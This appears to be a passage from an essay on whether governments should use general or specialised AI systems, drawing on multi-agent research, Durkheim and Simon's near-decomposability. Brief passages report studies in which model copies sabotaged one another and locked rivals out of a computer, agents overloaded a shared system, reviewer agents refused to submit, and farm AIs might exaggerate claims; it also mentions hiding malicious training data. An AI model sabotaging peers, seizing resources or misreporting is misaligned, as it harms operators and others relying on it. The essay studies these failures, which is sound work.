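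They then argue that large general models are harder to protect. One way to stop a model from revealing its training data is to add a little noise to every parameter during training, but the total noise grows with the number of parameters. More parameters also make it easier to hide malicious training examples, because honest examples are already so spread out that the malicious ones don't look unusual. General models also need many kinds of data, often collected from across the web, which makes harmful or private material hard to find and remove.

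This is a good argument for training small models on carefully chosen data, but not for giving a general model a page of instructions about farming, because that model would keep all its parameters and everything it had learned from the web. Most of the specialised systems a government could set up quickly would be general models with added instructions.

Their argument from engineering applies more widely. Like Hyland and colleagues, they favour modular design, and add that a module with a narrow, clearly defined job is easier to study. SHA-256, a function that produces a short digital fingerprint of a file, does so little that researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. If several suppliers built farming systems that worked with the same inputs and outputs, the region could replace one without rebuilding its water system.

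Many government tasks, however, have no precise definition. Nobody can state exactly what counts as a fair relief payment, the way an engineer can state what SHA-256 should return for a given file. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that systems which are hard to specify need clearly specified governance instead. They also warn against "hypertelia", a term from biology for a feature that has grown too much for its purpose, like antlers so heavy that they hinder the deer. Similarly, a farming system tuned perfectly to wheat in a normal year might be useless in a drought.

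Their historical comparison is less convincing. They point to company towns, where one employer also ran the shops, schools and housing, as a warning about organisations that try to do everything. But workers in those towns depended on their employer for almost everything, so the failures may have had more to do with the employer's power than with a lack of specialisation.

### What general models gain

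The most direct advantage of generality is transfer, where learning one task improves performance on another. A model that has learned to read contracts may also be better at reading water regulations. El-Mhamdi and colleagues present a statistical version of this argument, Stein's paradox, as a challenge to their own view. Under standard assumptions, someone who estimates three or more quantities can reduce the total expected error by using the data for all of them together, even if the quantities are unrelated.

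The region could therefore estimate crop losses more accurately overall by pooling data from all its valleys, but pooling can make the estimate for an unusual valley worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also reply that the argument leaves out the cost of the extra computing and assumes that all the data are safe to combine. In practice, pooled records can reveal people's identities, and false data from one source can affect the results for everyone.

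Economies of scale also favour a few large models. Training is a fixed cost, so a developer that sells one model to a thousand departments can spend far more on it than any one department could. The general model may then outperform a specialised one simply because it has had much more training.

BloombergGPT is the best-known early example. In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced a 50-billion-parameter model trained on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. OpenAI's general model GPT-4, released the same month, soon did better on most of the public financial tests used to compare them.

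This example shows that a much larger general model can overtake a specialised one. It doesn't show that specialised training is useless, because GPT-4 had far more computing power as well as broader training. A department could now test the newest general model with and without extra training on the department's own records. This extra training costs much less than building a specialised model from scratch, and the department can repeat it whenever a better general model appears.

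### When a team of agents beats one

A government could also divide work among several copies of a general model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step combined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had an orchestrator but agents could also message one another directly. The experiments covered nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, with 260 combinations in all. All the designs used the same tools and prompts, and roughly the same computing budget.

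| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | from +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | from −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | from −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | from −15% to −2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% for independent teams, −19% for centralised teams |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | from −70% to −39% |

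On average, using a team lowered performance by 0.3 per cent, but the effect varied greatly between tasks. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news while another studied company filings and a third looked at operations. In the Minecraft tasks, the steps had to be done in order. A single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. Teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check materials that every agent could already see.

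Teams also needed much more discussion. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, compared with 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid team. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that turns increased faster than the number of agents. In a smaller test of team size, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven agents and got worse with nine. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in web development, where the amount of text each agent processed fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then began to rise. The amount of text doesn't measure the quality of the work, but this fall and rise is what one would expect from Becker and Murphy's model.

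Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. In 15 of 16 further comparisons, the rule correctly predicted whether the best team would help, though each comparison used only 20 tasks. The statistical term behind the rule failed a stricter check, and centralised teams did badly on command-line tasks even though single agents succeeded at them well under 45 per cent of the time. A department should probably pay more attention to whether its task divides into parts that agents can do at the same time than to the 45 per cent threshold.

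Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on work closer to public administration. Their agents had to help simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company while following written policies. The multi-agent team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on policy. Its success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than a single agent's, and it did worse in 12 of the 13 main comparisons. In the two comparisons where the rule clearly predicted a benefit, the team's success rate was 13 and 22 points lower.

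Yang and Shi disclose an important flaw in the team. The orchestrator didn't have the list of commands that the database accepted, and when the database agent was told to change records, it carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. A better-designed team might have done much better. But government departments also send each other requests that don't fit the recipient's procedures, so the flaw is a realistic example of the difficulty of coordination.

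When a team of agents does beat a single agent, it may just be because the team used more computing power. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined 123 comparisons, drawn from nine published studies, in which a team beat one attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them, for example by taking the most common answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same reasoning budget on questions that required several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0 per cent and the main team design 37.6 per cent. The team did better with 100 tokens, but that was too few for either to reason usefully.

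Tran and Kiela offer a theoretical explanation. If an agent writes a message using only the documents it has read, an ideal reader of those documents could do at least as well as someone who saw only the message. Real models aren't ideal readers, so a team that filters the documents may help when they are long or full of irrelevant material. A general system given forty years of river records, every farm's accounts and the whole tax code could benefit from such filtering.

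Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that messages can also help when each agent has evidence the others lack. This would be the case in the drought region if privacy rules separated its farm and tax records. But the agents still have to share the right facts and interpret them correctly. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the clues to a problem among agents and let them debate, the agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

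### Whether roles or different models help

The agents in a team often have different roles, but the roles may contribute little. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied teams with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, then removed all instructions about roles. The agents largely stopped dividing the work, but their first answers were no less accurate.

Teams without roles were also better at correcting a wrong answer. In the other teams, the reviewer often refused to submit an answer, so the team missed an automatic marker's feedback. When Yang, Thakur and colleagues forced one of these teams to submit an answer in every round, the share of wrong answers that it corrected rose from 19.8 to 61.3 per cent. A government rarely has such a marker, and a bad water release could cause a flood, so the caution that was harmful in this experiment might be useful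 in the drought region. Still, the result shows that a role can affect a team more through the decisions it controls than through the expertise it is supposed to provide.

Other evidence is more favourable to roles. *TeamLLM* (2026) found that removing roles made teams consistently worse at long, multi-step tasks, although teams without roles still beat the baseline. The benefit of roles may therefore depend on how varied the work is.

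Using different models in different roles may help more. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tested teams with a planner, an executor and a verifier. Teams that used one model throughout scored between 68 and 73 per cent, about the same as a single agent. The best team used three different models. Adding a verifier was worthwhile only if the verifier could have planned better than the planner. This resembles comparative advantage, since the result depends on matching each model to the right job. But on web research, Kim, Gu and colleagues found that centralised teams that mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

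It can be hard to tell which agent is responsible for poor results. In *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), an agent that managed a company's knowledge base seemed the weakest, partly because it often received tasks only after several other agents had worked on them. If the region's budget system always worked from the other two systems' reports, its errors might likewise be a poor measure of how well it budgets.

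These experiments mostly split up work that one agent could have done with the same information and the same owner. They give a government little reason to divide such work unless the parts can be done at the same time. They provide much less evidence about systems that must stay separate because of privacy law or because they belong to different people.

### A few general models with many roles

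Developers might train only a few general models, while governments and companies use them in thousands of specialised roles. Training is expensive and knowledge transfers between tasks, but these pressures toward generality mostly limit the number of models. Restricted data, legal mandates and separate owners mostly increase the number of roles.

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, predict that developers will adapt general models to a wide range of jobs, including giving farmers advice suited to their local geography. *One Model, Many Minds* (2026) explores an even closer combination of generality and specialisation, in which one model takes on roles such as mathematician, doctor and sceptic that would otherwise be divided among separate agents passing messages to each other.

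The drought region could run its water, farming and budget systems on one general model while giving each system its own data, permissions and tests. A small model could handle routine relief claims. The region would avoid paying for three large models and could still keep farm accounts out of the budget system.

The region would also depend heavily on one supplier. A price rise or a faulty update could affect all three systems on the same day, and a security breach could expose data from every department. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud services that compromised several American institutions and may have endangered other customers. The three systems would also share the general model's blind spots. To protect itself from either problem, the region would have to pay for at least one system that didn't run on that model.

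This arrangement seems more likely than either a single system for everything or a separately trained model for every domain, but it is easy to undo. A hydrologist can't quickly become a tax expert, but an administrator could merge two AI roles by giving one system the other's data and permissions. People would suggest doing this whenever departments failed to coordinate, such as when a report got lost between them. Roles might emerge among agents without anyone assigning them, but the boundaries between government systems would last only as long as the law, or the people in charge, kept them in place.

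## When a collection of AI systems becomes a society

A government's separate AI systems can still depend on each other. The farming system needs the water system's forecasts to recommend what to plant, and the budget system needs figures from both. The sociologist Émile Durkheim thought this kind of dependence held modern societies together. Some AI researchers now describe collections of AI systems as societies too, though they disagree about what makes a collection a society.

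### Durkheim on dependence and rules

In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), Durkheim described two kinds of bond between people. Members of small traditional communities did similar work and shared the same beliefs, and he called the bond between them mechanical solidarity. Specialists have less in common but depend on each other, as a baker depends on a miller and the miller on a farmer. Durkheim called this bond organic solidarity, because the organs of a body also do different jobs and can't survive alone.

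Durkheim didn't think that needing one another was enough to hold a society together. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had pictured industrial society as a mass of private contracts, which people made because both sides gained. Durkheim objected that an alliance based on interest ends when the interest does. Contracts also rely on rules that the parties didn't write, such as which promises a court will enforce. He expected such rules to grow out of habit when specialists dealt with each other often enough. If work changed too fast for rules to form, as he thought it had in large-scale industry, people who depended on one another would end up in conflict. He called this lack of rules anomie.

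Dependence therefore creates a need for rules but doesn't supply them. Dependence alone also doesn't make a society, since a heart depends on the lungs and the two aren't a society. Adding rules brings a group closer to being one, but perhaps not close enough. The drought region's mandates might require the water system to publish its releases by six each morning and name an engineer to settle disputes about them. The three systems would then have both dependence and rules, but a well-run factory line has both too, and we wouldn't usually call it a society.

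### Four properties of an agent society

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a population of AI agents must have four properties to count as a society.

Agents have individualised objectives if each pursues its own interests, or its user's, and could keep doing so when those interests conflict with other agents' interests or with the purpose of the whole system. Agents can meet this definition even if their objectives are the same, as in a market where all the traders want to make money.

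Rules and governance are shared constraints on what agents may do and see, with some way of settling disputes and dealing with violations. Agents that merely encounter each other on the open internet have no such shared rules or governance. Autonomy means the agents make the decisions themselves, although a person may give them a general goal.

The last property is scale and complexity. The population must be large, and its members must interact over time in ways that produce patterns nobody could find by studying them one by one. Chatbots with billions of users lack this property, because the chatbots form no lasting relationships and don't influence one another.

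Lee and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and they think no existing system has all four properties. They discuss the first three cases below, mostly by pointing out which property each one lacks. The other entries follow from Lee and colleagues' definitions.

| Case | Individualised objectives | Rules and governance | Autonomy | Scale and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder and reviewer writing software | No | Yes | Partly | No |
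| Trading algorithms on an exchange | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| The drought region's three systems | No | Yes | Partly | No |

The software team has three functions but one objective, so Lee and colleagues treat the whole team as the smallest unit that acts independently. The trading algorithms make money for rival firms under strict rules, but they carry out strategies that the firms wrote, so the members of any society here would be the firms.

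Moltbook opened in January 2026, and AI agents post, comment and vote on it. Readers can't tell from an agent's public posts whether the agent decided to write them or its owner told it to. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million agents then registered, so one person could be behind many agents. Lee and colleagues conclude that Moltbook is useful for studying large-scale interaction but gives little evidence of autonomy or stable objectives.

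### Whether the test is too strict

The drought region's systems don't qualify as a society because they serve one government and there are only three of them. Giving them goals that can conflict, such as full reservoirs for one and a good harvest for another, might satisfy the first property, but there would still be only three.

Some people will find this too demanding. Biologists speak of insect societies, although the workers in a beehive have few interests of their own. Durkheim saw organic solidarity even in marriage, which has only two members. The staff of a government department also serve a common goal, yet it seems natural to call them part of society.

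The department is a poor comparison, though, because its staff have families, debts and political opinions, and they can resign. They belong to society because of everything they do besides their jobs, whereas the water system has only its job. If the assembly no longer wants the system, the region can switch it off without wronging it in the way it would wrong a hydrologist by dismissing them, although some philosophers would dispute this if AI systems could have interests. The requirement of individualised objectives captures this difference fairly well.

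The autonomy requirement is harder to defend. Lee and colleagues say that any collective pattern among trading algorithms follows from human design choices. But no firm designed the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of instability to the interaction of automated systems. So a population of simple programs can produce the irreducible patterns that are supposed to make social explanation necessary. Regulators would have to study such a population as they study a society, even if one refused to call it that.

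Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn the four properties into adjustable quantities, for example by varying how many actions an agent may take or how often the platform audits it. If the properties come in degrees, the exact point at which a collection of AI systems becomes a society matters less.

Whether the drought region's AIs count as a society also depends on which systems are included. Suppose 2,000 farms each have an AI that buys water, files relief claims and bargains with neighbours for its owner. These systems have different owners, follow common rules and deal with one another all season. Together they might pass the test for a society, with the government's three systems acting somewhat like officials among them. The assembly can have the government's water system rebuilt if it behaves badly, but it can't rebuild a farmer's AI, so it has to govern the farmers' systems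 through rules and penalties.

### Roles and conventions that nobody assigned

If Durkheim was right that rules grow out of regular contact, agents that deal with one another regularly should develop some rules without being instructed to. Several experiments seem to show this, but the main difficulty is telling how much of the agents' behaviour came from the interaction and how much was already in the model or the prompt.

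Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, put ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. All ran on the same small model, Llama 2 7B, and none started with a personality or memories. At each of 100 steps, each agent wrote a message to anyone within five squares, summarised its situation for later use, and chose whether to move or stay.

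The agents' private summaries came to differ a lot, but the messages they wrote became similar within each cluster. One agent used the hashtag "#cooperation" in the first step, a neighbour copied it, and a third started using it after joining their cluster. Agents also began to mention caves, hills and treasure that didn't exist. By the end, one agent's notes described an alliance of ten explorers looking for hidden treasure, with rotating leaders and regular check-ins.

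Takata and colleagues gave the agents a Myers–Briggs personality test before and after. Nine of the ten began with the same type. By the end there were five types, which the researchers describe as broadly leader-like and follower-like. This is weak evidence that the agents took on roles, because many psychologists consider the test unreliable, several of the initial scores were so close to the middle that a few changed answers could produce a new type, and nobody measured whether the "leaders" led other agents.

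Takata and colleagues ran the simulation ten times at each of six message ranges, including a control range of zero, where agents could not receive each other's messages. Fewer personality types appeared without messages, so communication did add variety. But the same type was the most common at every range, which suggests that the personalities owed much to the model's own tendencies. The treasure hunt probably came from training data as well, since that data includes many adventure stories.

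Conventions are easier to measure. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had agents play a naming game in pairs. Both agents choose a name from a list, and they score points if their choices match. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds, so none can see what the whole population is doing, but populations still settle on a single name.

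The name a population settles on is often predictable. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they preferred A before the first round, and the populations agreed on A. With only two names available, all 40 runs ended in X rather than Y, M rather than Q, and Alice rather than Bob. Only the choice between F and J varied. F won 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Lee and colleagues stress that populations can develop a strong bias even when individual agents start without one. That could happen if agents have no initial preference but react more strongly to an early success with one name than with the other. The agreement comes from the interaction, but its content depends heavily on the model. If farms' AI systems all ran on one model, they might quickly agree on a customary share of the river, and that share might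 reflect the model's biases.

The boldest claims come from *Project Sid* (2024), in which the company Altera ran between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. The paper reports that the agents took up specialised roles on their own, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion. Altera calls the results preliminary, which seems right. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) lists the project among simulations that impose goals or roles on agents, and among those whose findings rest on single runs. Minecraft also has well-known jobs, such as farming and mining, that will appear in the training data of any model trained on the web.

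*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a clearer case of specialisation. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and set up a forum where they could talk. Nobody assigned roles, but the agents built tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21.

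That comparison favours the group, which processed about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the code. About half the flaws it found were outside the parts where the separate agents had to look. Within those parts, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the group did add variety. The specialisation seems real, but it didn't clearly make the agents more efficient.

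### Running the same society ten times

Alisch and colleagues ran the same population of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point, because a single simulation can't show whether a pattern would recur. The agents had no task. Each had a written personality, kept its own memories, and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats.

In every run, almost every agent talked to many others at first, but after 65 hours most contact took place within a small number of lasting pairs. Some pairs formed in run after run. A few agents could produce this repetition by pairing up with all the others, so Alisch and colleagues compared the results with a baseline that kept each agent's number of lasting partners but shuffled who they were. Pairs that formed in at least five of the ten runs were 2.7 times as common as in this baseline.

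Two agents were roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times as likely as average to become a lasting pair if both expressed similar and unusually strong emotions or traits when they first met. Similar personalities didn't explain the pairs, and predicted them less well than how the agents expressed themselves at that first meeting.

To find out what shapes an agent's behaviour, Alisch and colleagues swapped personality prompts or memories between an agent with a strongly authoritarian personality and twenty ordinary ones. Either swap moved the recipient about 60 per cent of the way toward the other agent's results on a set of personality tests, and memories had slightly more effect. Both the prompt that a person writes and what the agent has since written down for itself therefore matter a great deal. A government that checks its water AI's instructions every month should also read the notes the AI keeps.

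These results have limits. All the swaps involved the same authoritarian agent, and Alisch and colleagues showed particular pairs recurring for only one model with one set of personalities. When they used Llama 4 Scout, first meetings no longer predicted which pairs would last. They also expect agents with shared tasks or scarce resources to keep wider networks. The agents developed something like friendships, but no division of labour and no rules.

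The experiment is still much better evidence than Moltbook, where nobody can restart the population or find out who wrote an agent's instructions. Alisch and colleagues cite studies which found that networks of AI agents, including Moltbook, are concentrated around a smaller core of members than human networks are. This might be due to how language models behave in groups, or just to a few very active owners.

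### Debate inside a single model

Some researchers look for societies inside a single model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They propose that this reasoning resembles a conversation among people with different personalities and expertise, and that the conversation helps the model reach the right answer.

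The researchers first gave 8,262 problems to reasoning models and to similar models without the extra reasoning training, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro look for signs of conversation in the models' working. The working of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was about 35 percentage points more likely than that of its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to contain a question followed by an answer, and about 21 points more likely to switch to a different viewpoint. Differences in length didn't explain this. In R1's working on a chemistry problem, Gemini identified five voices, including a sceptic who kept checking the others' assumptions.

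Kim, Lai and colleagues then took a smaller model derived from R1 and amplified a part of its internal activity that corresponds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!" The model's score on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and its working became more conversational. Suppressing the activity lowered the score to 23.8 per cent. They also trained another small model on the puzzle, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Self-questioning and disagreement became more common in its working, although it was not rewarded for either.

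These experiments are good evidence that a conversational style can help a model reason, at least on puzzles like these. The claim that the reasoning contains several voices is less secure. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But those debates did have several speakers, so the test can't show whether a model's working contains several voices or one that sounds like several. Models learn from text full of arguments between people, so a model that checks its own work may just sound like two people arguing.

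Even if the voices are distinct, we can learn little from them about a society of separate systems, because they share one set of parameters, read the same text and receive one reward for the final answer. None has an owner, withholds information, refuses to take part or remembers the argument once work on the problem ends. By Lee and colleagues' test, they resemble the software team, with one objective and several functions. Like copies of one model, they would also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind simulating a discussion.

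The finding could count against using many systems. If one model can raise objections to its own plan, a government has less reason to pay for a second model to raise them, unless it needs one with different data, different training or the authority to reject the plan.

### Whether machine intelligence will grow as a society

Evans and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion, that the next great increase in intelligence will be social. They treat the study of reasoning models, which two of them also worked on, as one sign of this. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", through billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

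The main argument is historical. Primates with larger social groups evolved greater intelligence, language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to coordinate work over longer periods than any member could. One example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, as part of a system that was cleverer than he was.

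The history makes it plausible that connected AI systems could achieve more than isolated ones. But it is a record of the groups that succeeded, and many other cities and states collapsed because their members couldn't cooperate. Sumerian scribes could also rely on centuries of custom, which AI agents don't have.

Anthropic's experiments show that individually capable agents can coordinate badly. In one, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same moment gave their separate versions of a program the same name. In another, agents competing for a computer system with limited capacity sent it 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117. Anthropic attributes such failures to conformity, meaning that agents running on the same model tend to do the same thing in the same situation. People would have made more varied mistakes, and some would have waited.

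Another experiment had three copies of a model each translate the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each copy soon assumed that the others were sabotaging its work and began sabotaging theirs, for instance by locking them out of the computer. Nobody had given the copies a hostile goal, but their instructions, though individually reasonable, were incompatible.

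Anthropic concludes in its 13 August page on multiagent systems that "[c]oordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." Alignment here means that a system behaves as people intend. Großmann (2026) quotes the sentence in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* but attributes it to an Anthropic page that he dates to January 2026.

The results are more mixed than the sentence suggests. With Mythos 5, one of the strongest models tested, 98 per cent of the disputes over the program ended in a truce, whereas older models mostly fought until one won or never settled. When four agents each held part of the evidence for a decision, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. Capability therefore seems to help. But a single agent with all the evidence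 was right almost every time, and in some of the disputes Mythos 5 locked its rivals out before it made peace. In a real reservoir, that lockout could matter more than the truce that followed.

Evidence about alignment supports the same conclusion. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes teams of agents that divided a software task into parts and solved each part separately, so that no agent kept track of the overall ethical aim. A single agent was more likely to consider the entire problem. Großmann also cites a study in which each agent had a default opinion and a tendency to conform, and conformity could push the whole population to the opposite view. He admits that none of the studies he cites proves that the individual agents were fully aligned to begin with, so better alignment might have prevented these problems.

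Trivedi and colleagues explain why it might not. They argue that cooperation depends on which of several stable patterns a group falls into, so it isn't a skill an agent can have by itself. Suppose the drought region shares out water according to what each farm's AI reports that it needs. If most farms report honestly, the region can spot-check the few high claims, and farms don't gain by exaggerating. If most farms exaggerate, the region cuts every claim by a third, and an honest farm gets too little water. Either pattern can last. A cleverer farm AI would still do best by following whichever pattern it found, so making all of them cleverer wouldn't move the region from exaggeration to honesty. Changing the rules might, for example by having the region measure soil moisture itself.

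Evans and colleagues don't really deny this. They say that developers should put as much effort into building institutions for agents as into building the agents themselves. They compare these institutions to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined no matter who fills them. So their prediction is best read as depending on somebody building the institutions. But courtrooms also rely on people who have learned what a judge is for and who will lose their careers if they take bribes. Anthropic notes that today's agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

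The drought region could provide some of this for its own three systems by keeping a public record of how accurate each one's forecasts were and giving each a way to object to the others' figures. Doing the same for the systems of 2,000 farms would be harder, because their owners can replace an AI with a bad record with a new one that has none.

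## Dividing policy into domains that affect one another

A public record of each system's accuracy is useful only if people can tell which results each system is responsible for. In the drought region that is often unclear, because the harvest depends on both the water releases and the choice of crops. Some problems divide much more cleanly, and there is a fairly precise account of why.

### Near-decomposability

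The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1962) gave this account in *The architecture of complexity*. He imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms let a little through, and the thin partitions between the cubicles in each room let a lot through. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees, and another has two at 24 and 30. After a few hours, each room will be near its own average, 15 degrees in one and 27 in the other. After several days, the whole building will be close to 21.

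In a building with two rooms, each divided into cubicles, anyone could predict the temperatures in one room fairly well over a few hours while ignoring the other room. Over several days the other room matters, but only through its average temperature. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. The parts are roughly independent in the short run and affect one another only through totals or averages in the long run.

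Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, had already worked out the mathematics. Suppose a table M records how strongly each variable affects every other. A nearly decomposable table has the form

M = D + εC

where D contains only the effects within each part, C contains the effects between parts, and ε is a small number. If ε is zero, the parts are completely separate. If it is small, the system behaves like a set of independent parts plus one simpler system that has a single variable for each part.

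Water and farming would meet this condition if the water system could manage the river each day without data on individual farms' crops, and needed only a monthly total for irrigation.

Dividing a problem can save a huge amount of work if each part can be solved separately. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who has to guess the whole combination will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief will need only about 500. Dividing government by domain saves work in this way only if officials can recognise a good water policy without knowing the farming policy.

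### Which policy areas divide well

Issuing passports and managing rivers probably have little effect on each other, so they can be treated as separate domains. Simon thought that most social systems can be divided almost as cleanly, since employees deal mainly with their own department, and the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and some economy-wide averages. He made an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy. The budget has similar links across government because every domain spends from it.

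The strength of a link between domains can also change. In a wet year the reservoirs hold enough for every crop, so water and farming hardly affect each other. In a drought, every field of lettuce takes water from something else. If the region drew up its mandates during wet years, it might overlook this link, which is strongest in a drought, when mistakes do the most damage.

The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's paper, calls Simon's assumption "a little optimistic". He points out that the connections between parts are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. For example, farms might pump groundwater for years without affecting a town's wells, until the water table drops below the town's pumps. Governments also have little theory to help them judge such links in advance. According to a text published by George Mason University, the study of near-decomposable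 systems in social science lacks stable foundations beyond Simon's own work.

### Two systems with the same goal

Suppose the water system has to choose between pumping water to the farms and conserving it, while the farming system chooses between thirsty crops and crops that tolerate drought. Both systems want whatever is best for the region, and they agree on what each combination is worth:

| | Dry crops | Thirsty crops |
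|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 10 | 0 |
| Pump | 3 | 8 |

Conserving water while planting dry crops protects the reservoirs and still produces a harvest. Pumping water to thirsty crops produces a larger harvest but drains the reservoirs. Pumping water to dry crops wastes most of it, and thirsty crops die if nobody pumps.

If neither system knows what the other will do, each might treat the other's two options as equally likely. The water system then calculates an average of 5.5 for pumping (8 or 3) and 5 for conserving (10 or 0), so it pumps. The farming system calculates an average of 6.5 for dry crops (10 or 3) and 4 for thirsty ones (8 or 0), so it picks dry crops. The region gets 3, although the systems have the same goal and neither miscalculated.

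Cleverer systems could do even worse. Suppose each system predicts what the other would choose if it assumed even odds, and responds to that prediction. The water system predicts dry crops, so it conserves. The farming system predicts pumping, so it picks thirsty crops. The region then gets 0. If both reason one step further, they return to pumping and dry crops, which gives 3, and each additional step switches the result between 0 and 3.

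The even odds are an assumption, and a little information would change the result. The water system would conserve if it estimated the chance of dry crops at above 8/15, or about 53 per cent.

### Ways of repairing the result

Perfect coordination would raise the result from 3 to 10, so a repair is worthwhile if it takes away less than 7 points. The simplest repair is communication. If the water system announces that it will conserve, the farming system will choose dry crops. The message can be one word long, but both systems have to interpret it the same way. The water system might use "conserve" to mean a 10 per cent cut, while the farming system takes it to mean no irrigation at all. The systems also need a rule about which of them must keep to its announced plan, because if they announce their original plans at the same moment and each then adapts to the other's, they end up conserving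 water and planting thirsty crops.

Making the choices in sequence provides such a rule. A water system that went first and anticipated the farming system's response would conserve, because pumping leads to thirsty crops and a value of 8, while conserving leads to dry crops and 10. If it instead assumed even odds of either crop, it would pump, and the region would get 8. A farming system that went first and assumed even odds about water would pick dry crops, and the water system would then conserve, giving the region 10. Any sequence causes delay, however. Farmers might miss the planting season while they waited for a decision on water, and whichever system went first couldn't easily respond if heavy rain came later.

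The region could instead make a joint decision, comparing all four combinations and choosing the best. This always gives 10 in the example, but the work grows quickly as systems and options are added. Three systems with ten options each have 30 options to consider separately, but 1,000 combinations. Twenty systems with two options each have more than a million combinations. The region would also be using a single general system for this part of its work, and that system would need authority over both domains and perhaps data that farmers gave to the farming system in confidence.

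Simon's distinction between the short and long run suggests a compromise. Once each spring, the region could jointly decide the total amount of irrigation and the general mix of crops. The water system could then set daily releases, and the farming system could advise individual farms, without consulting each other about every detail. This would work as long as the spring plan remained roughly right, so the region would need to reconsider it if the reservoirs fell much faster than expected.

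### Separate votes on linked issues

Elected assemblies also have problems when they decide linked questions one at a time. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that when voters answer three yes-or-no questions, the winning combination of answers can be the one with the fewest supporters. An earlier draft by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker gives an example in which 13 voters choose a president, a senator and a representative. The example also works for the region's assembly, with the same numbers.

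Suppose the emergency fund can pay for either farm relief or water tankers, but the region can't afford both without a new levy. The 13 members of the assembly vote like this:

| Levy | Relief | Tankers | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| No | No | Yes | 3 |
| No | No | No | 1 |

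The levy fails by 7 votes to 6, and relief and tankers each pass by 7 votes to 6. The assembly has approved two programmes and rejected the levy that would have paid for them, which is the only package nobody voted for.

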